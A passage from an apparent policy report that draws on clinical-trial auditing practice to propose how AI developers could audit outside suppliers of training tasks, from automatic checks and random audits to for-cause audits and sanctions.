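Such a rule deters only suppliers that know about it, so the developer should announce that it audits and define what counts as a defect, but keep secret which tasks it audits. It is unclear how much known monitoring deters cheating in trials. ADAMON found no sign that visits prevented later mistakes, but this may not apply to cheating, because people can't simply decide to stop making honest mistakes.

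Buyers also have an incentive to accept doubtful tasks, for example when a team needs 2,000 tasks for next month's training run. Trial sponsors have to appoint auditors who are independent of the trial, and a developer could similarly let people outside the training team make the final decision on which tasks to accept. Complaints from FDA inspectors suggest that this independence protects findings only if no other office can easily overrule them.

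Secrecy makes these problems worse. Suppliers often don't know how customers use their environments, so they may never learn what failed, and competing developers have little reason to warn one another. Trial sponsors are not much more open. Cragg and colleagues list commercial sensitivity and reputational concerns among the possible reasons why so little evidence about monitoring is published.

Developers could share a blacklist of suppliers, but a fair one would need something like the FDA's hearings, and a joint boycott by large buyers might break competition law. Requiring suppliers to notify every buyer of a faulty product would be simpler. The notice would identify the version and the fault but not the customer who found it.

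### From automatic comparison to for-cause audit

These checks vary widely in cost, so a developer should apply the cheap ones to everything and keep the expensive ones for a few cases. The sequence below is a proposal that nobody has tested on environment suppliers.

Automatic checks on every delivery would compare suppliers, search for duplicates, and apply fixed limits to technical failures and defects. When a check flags something, the developer would rerun the task and read some of the attempts. If the cause looks ordinary, the developer would ask the supplier for a repair.

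Random audits would cover all suppliers, flagged or not. For example, reviewers could examine 20 random tasks per quarter from each of 12 suppliers, without knowing who wrote them. At the 33 minutes per task that repairing SWE-bench Pro took, the 240 tasks would take about 130 hours. If 10% of tasks were defective and ρ were 0.02, the audit would estimate the overall defect rate to within about 4.5 percentage points.

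An independent auditor could also examine the records of two randomly chosen suppliers each quarter. Each supplier would then have about a 50% chance of being audited within a year.

Random audits are worth keeping, although a developer under pressure will want to drop them first because they mostly examine work that looks fine. Comparing suppliers can't detect a fault they all share, and a supplier that learns the automatic tests can write tasks to pass them. Random audits also measure how much the flags miss, which in TEMPER was a great deal. If reviewers find 18 defects in 180 tasks from nine unflagged suppliers, the developer learns that about a tenth of the work it considered safe is defective.

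A for-cause audit should follow when an ordinary fault can't explain the evidence, for instance when a supplier has resold copied tasks, altered a version history or concealed a subcontractor. The developer should save copies of everything before asking questions. It should then let the supplier explain, as the FDA does with investigators. Sanctions can start with repairs and a search for the underlying cause, then move to withholding payments and pausing orders. Under the trial guideline, sponsors should consider ending a contractor's participation when significant violations persist despite attempts to correct them.

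Ending a supplier's contract does not repair a model already trained on that supplier's tasks. A trial sponsor can exclude a bad site's patients and repeat the analysis, but a developer may have to repeat the training. The developer therefore needs its own record of which tasks went into which training run, and should audit as much as possible before the run begins.
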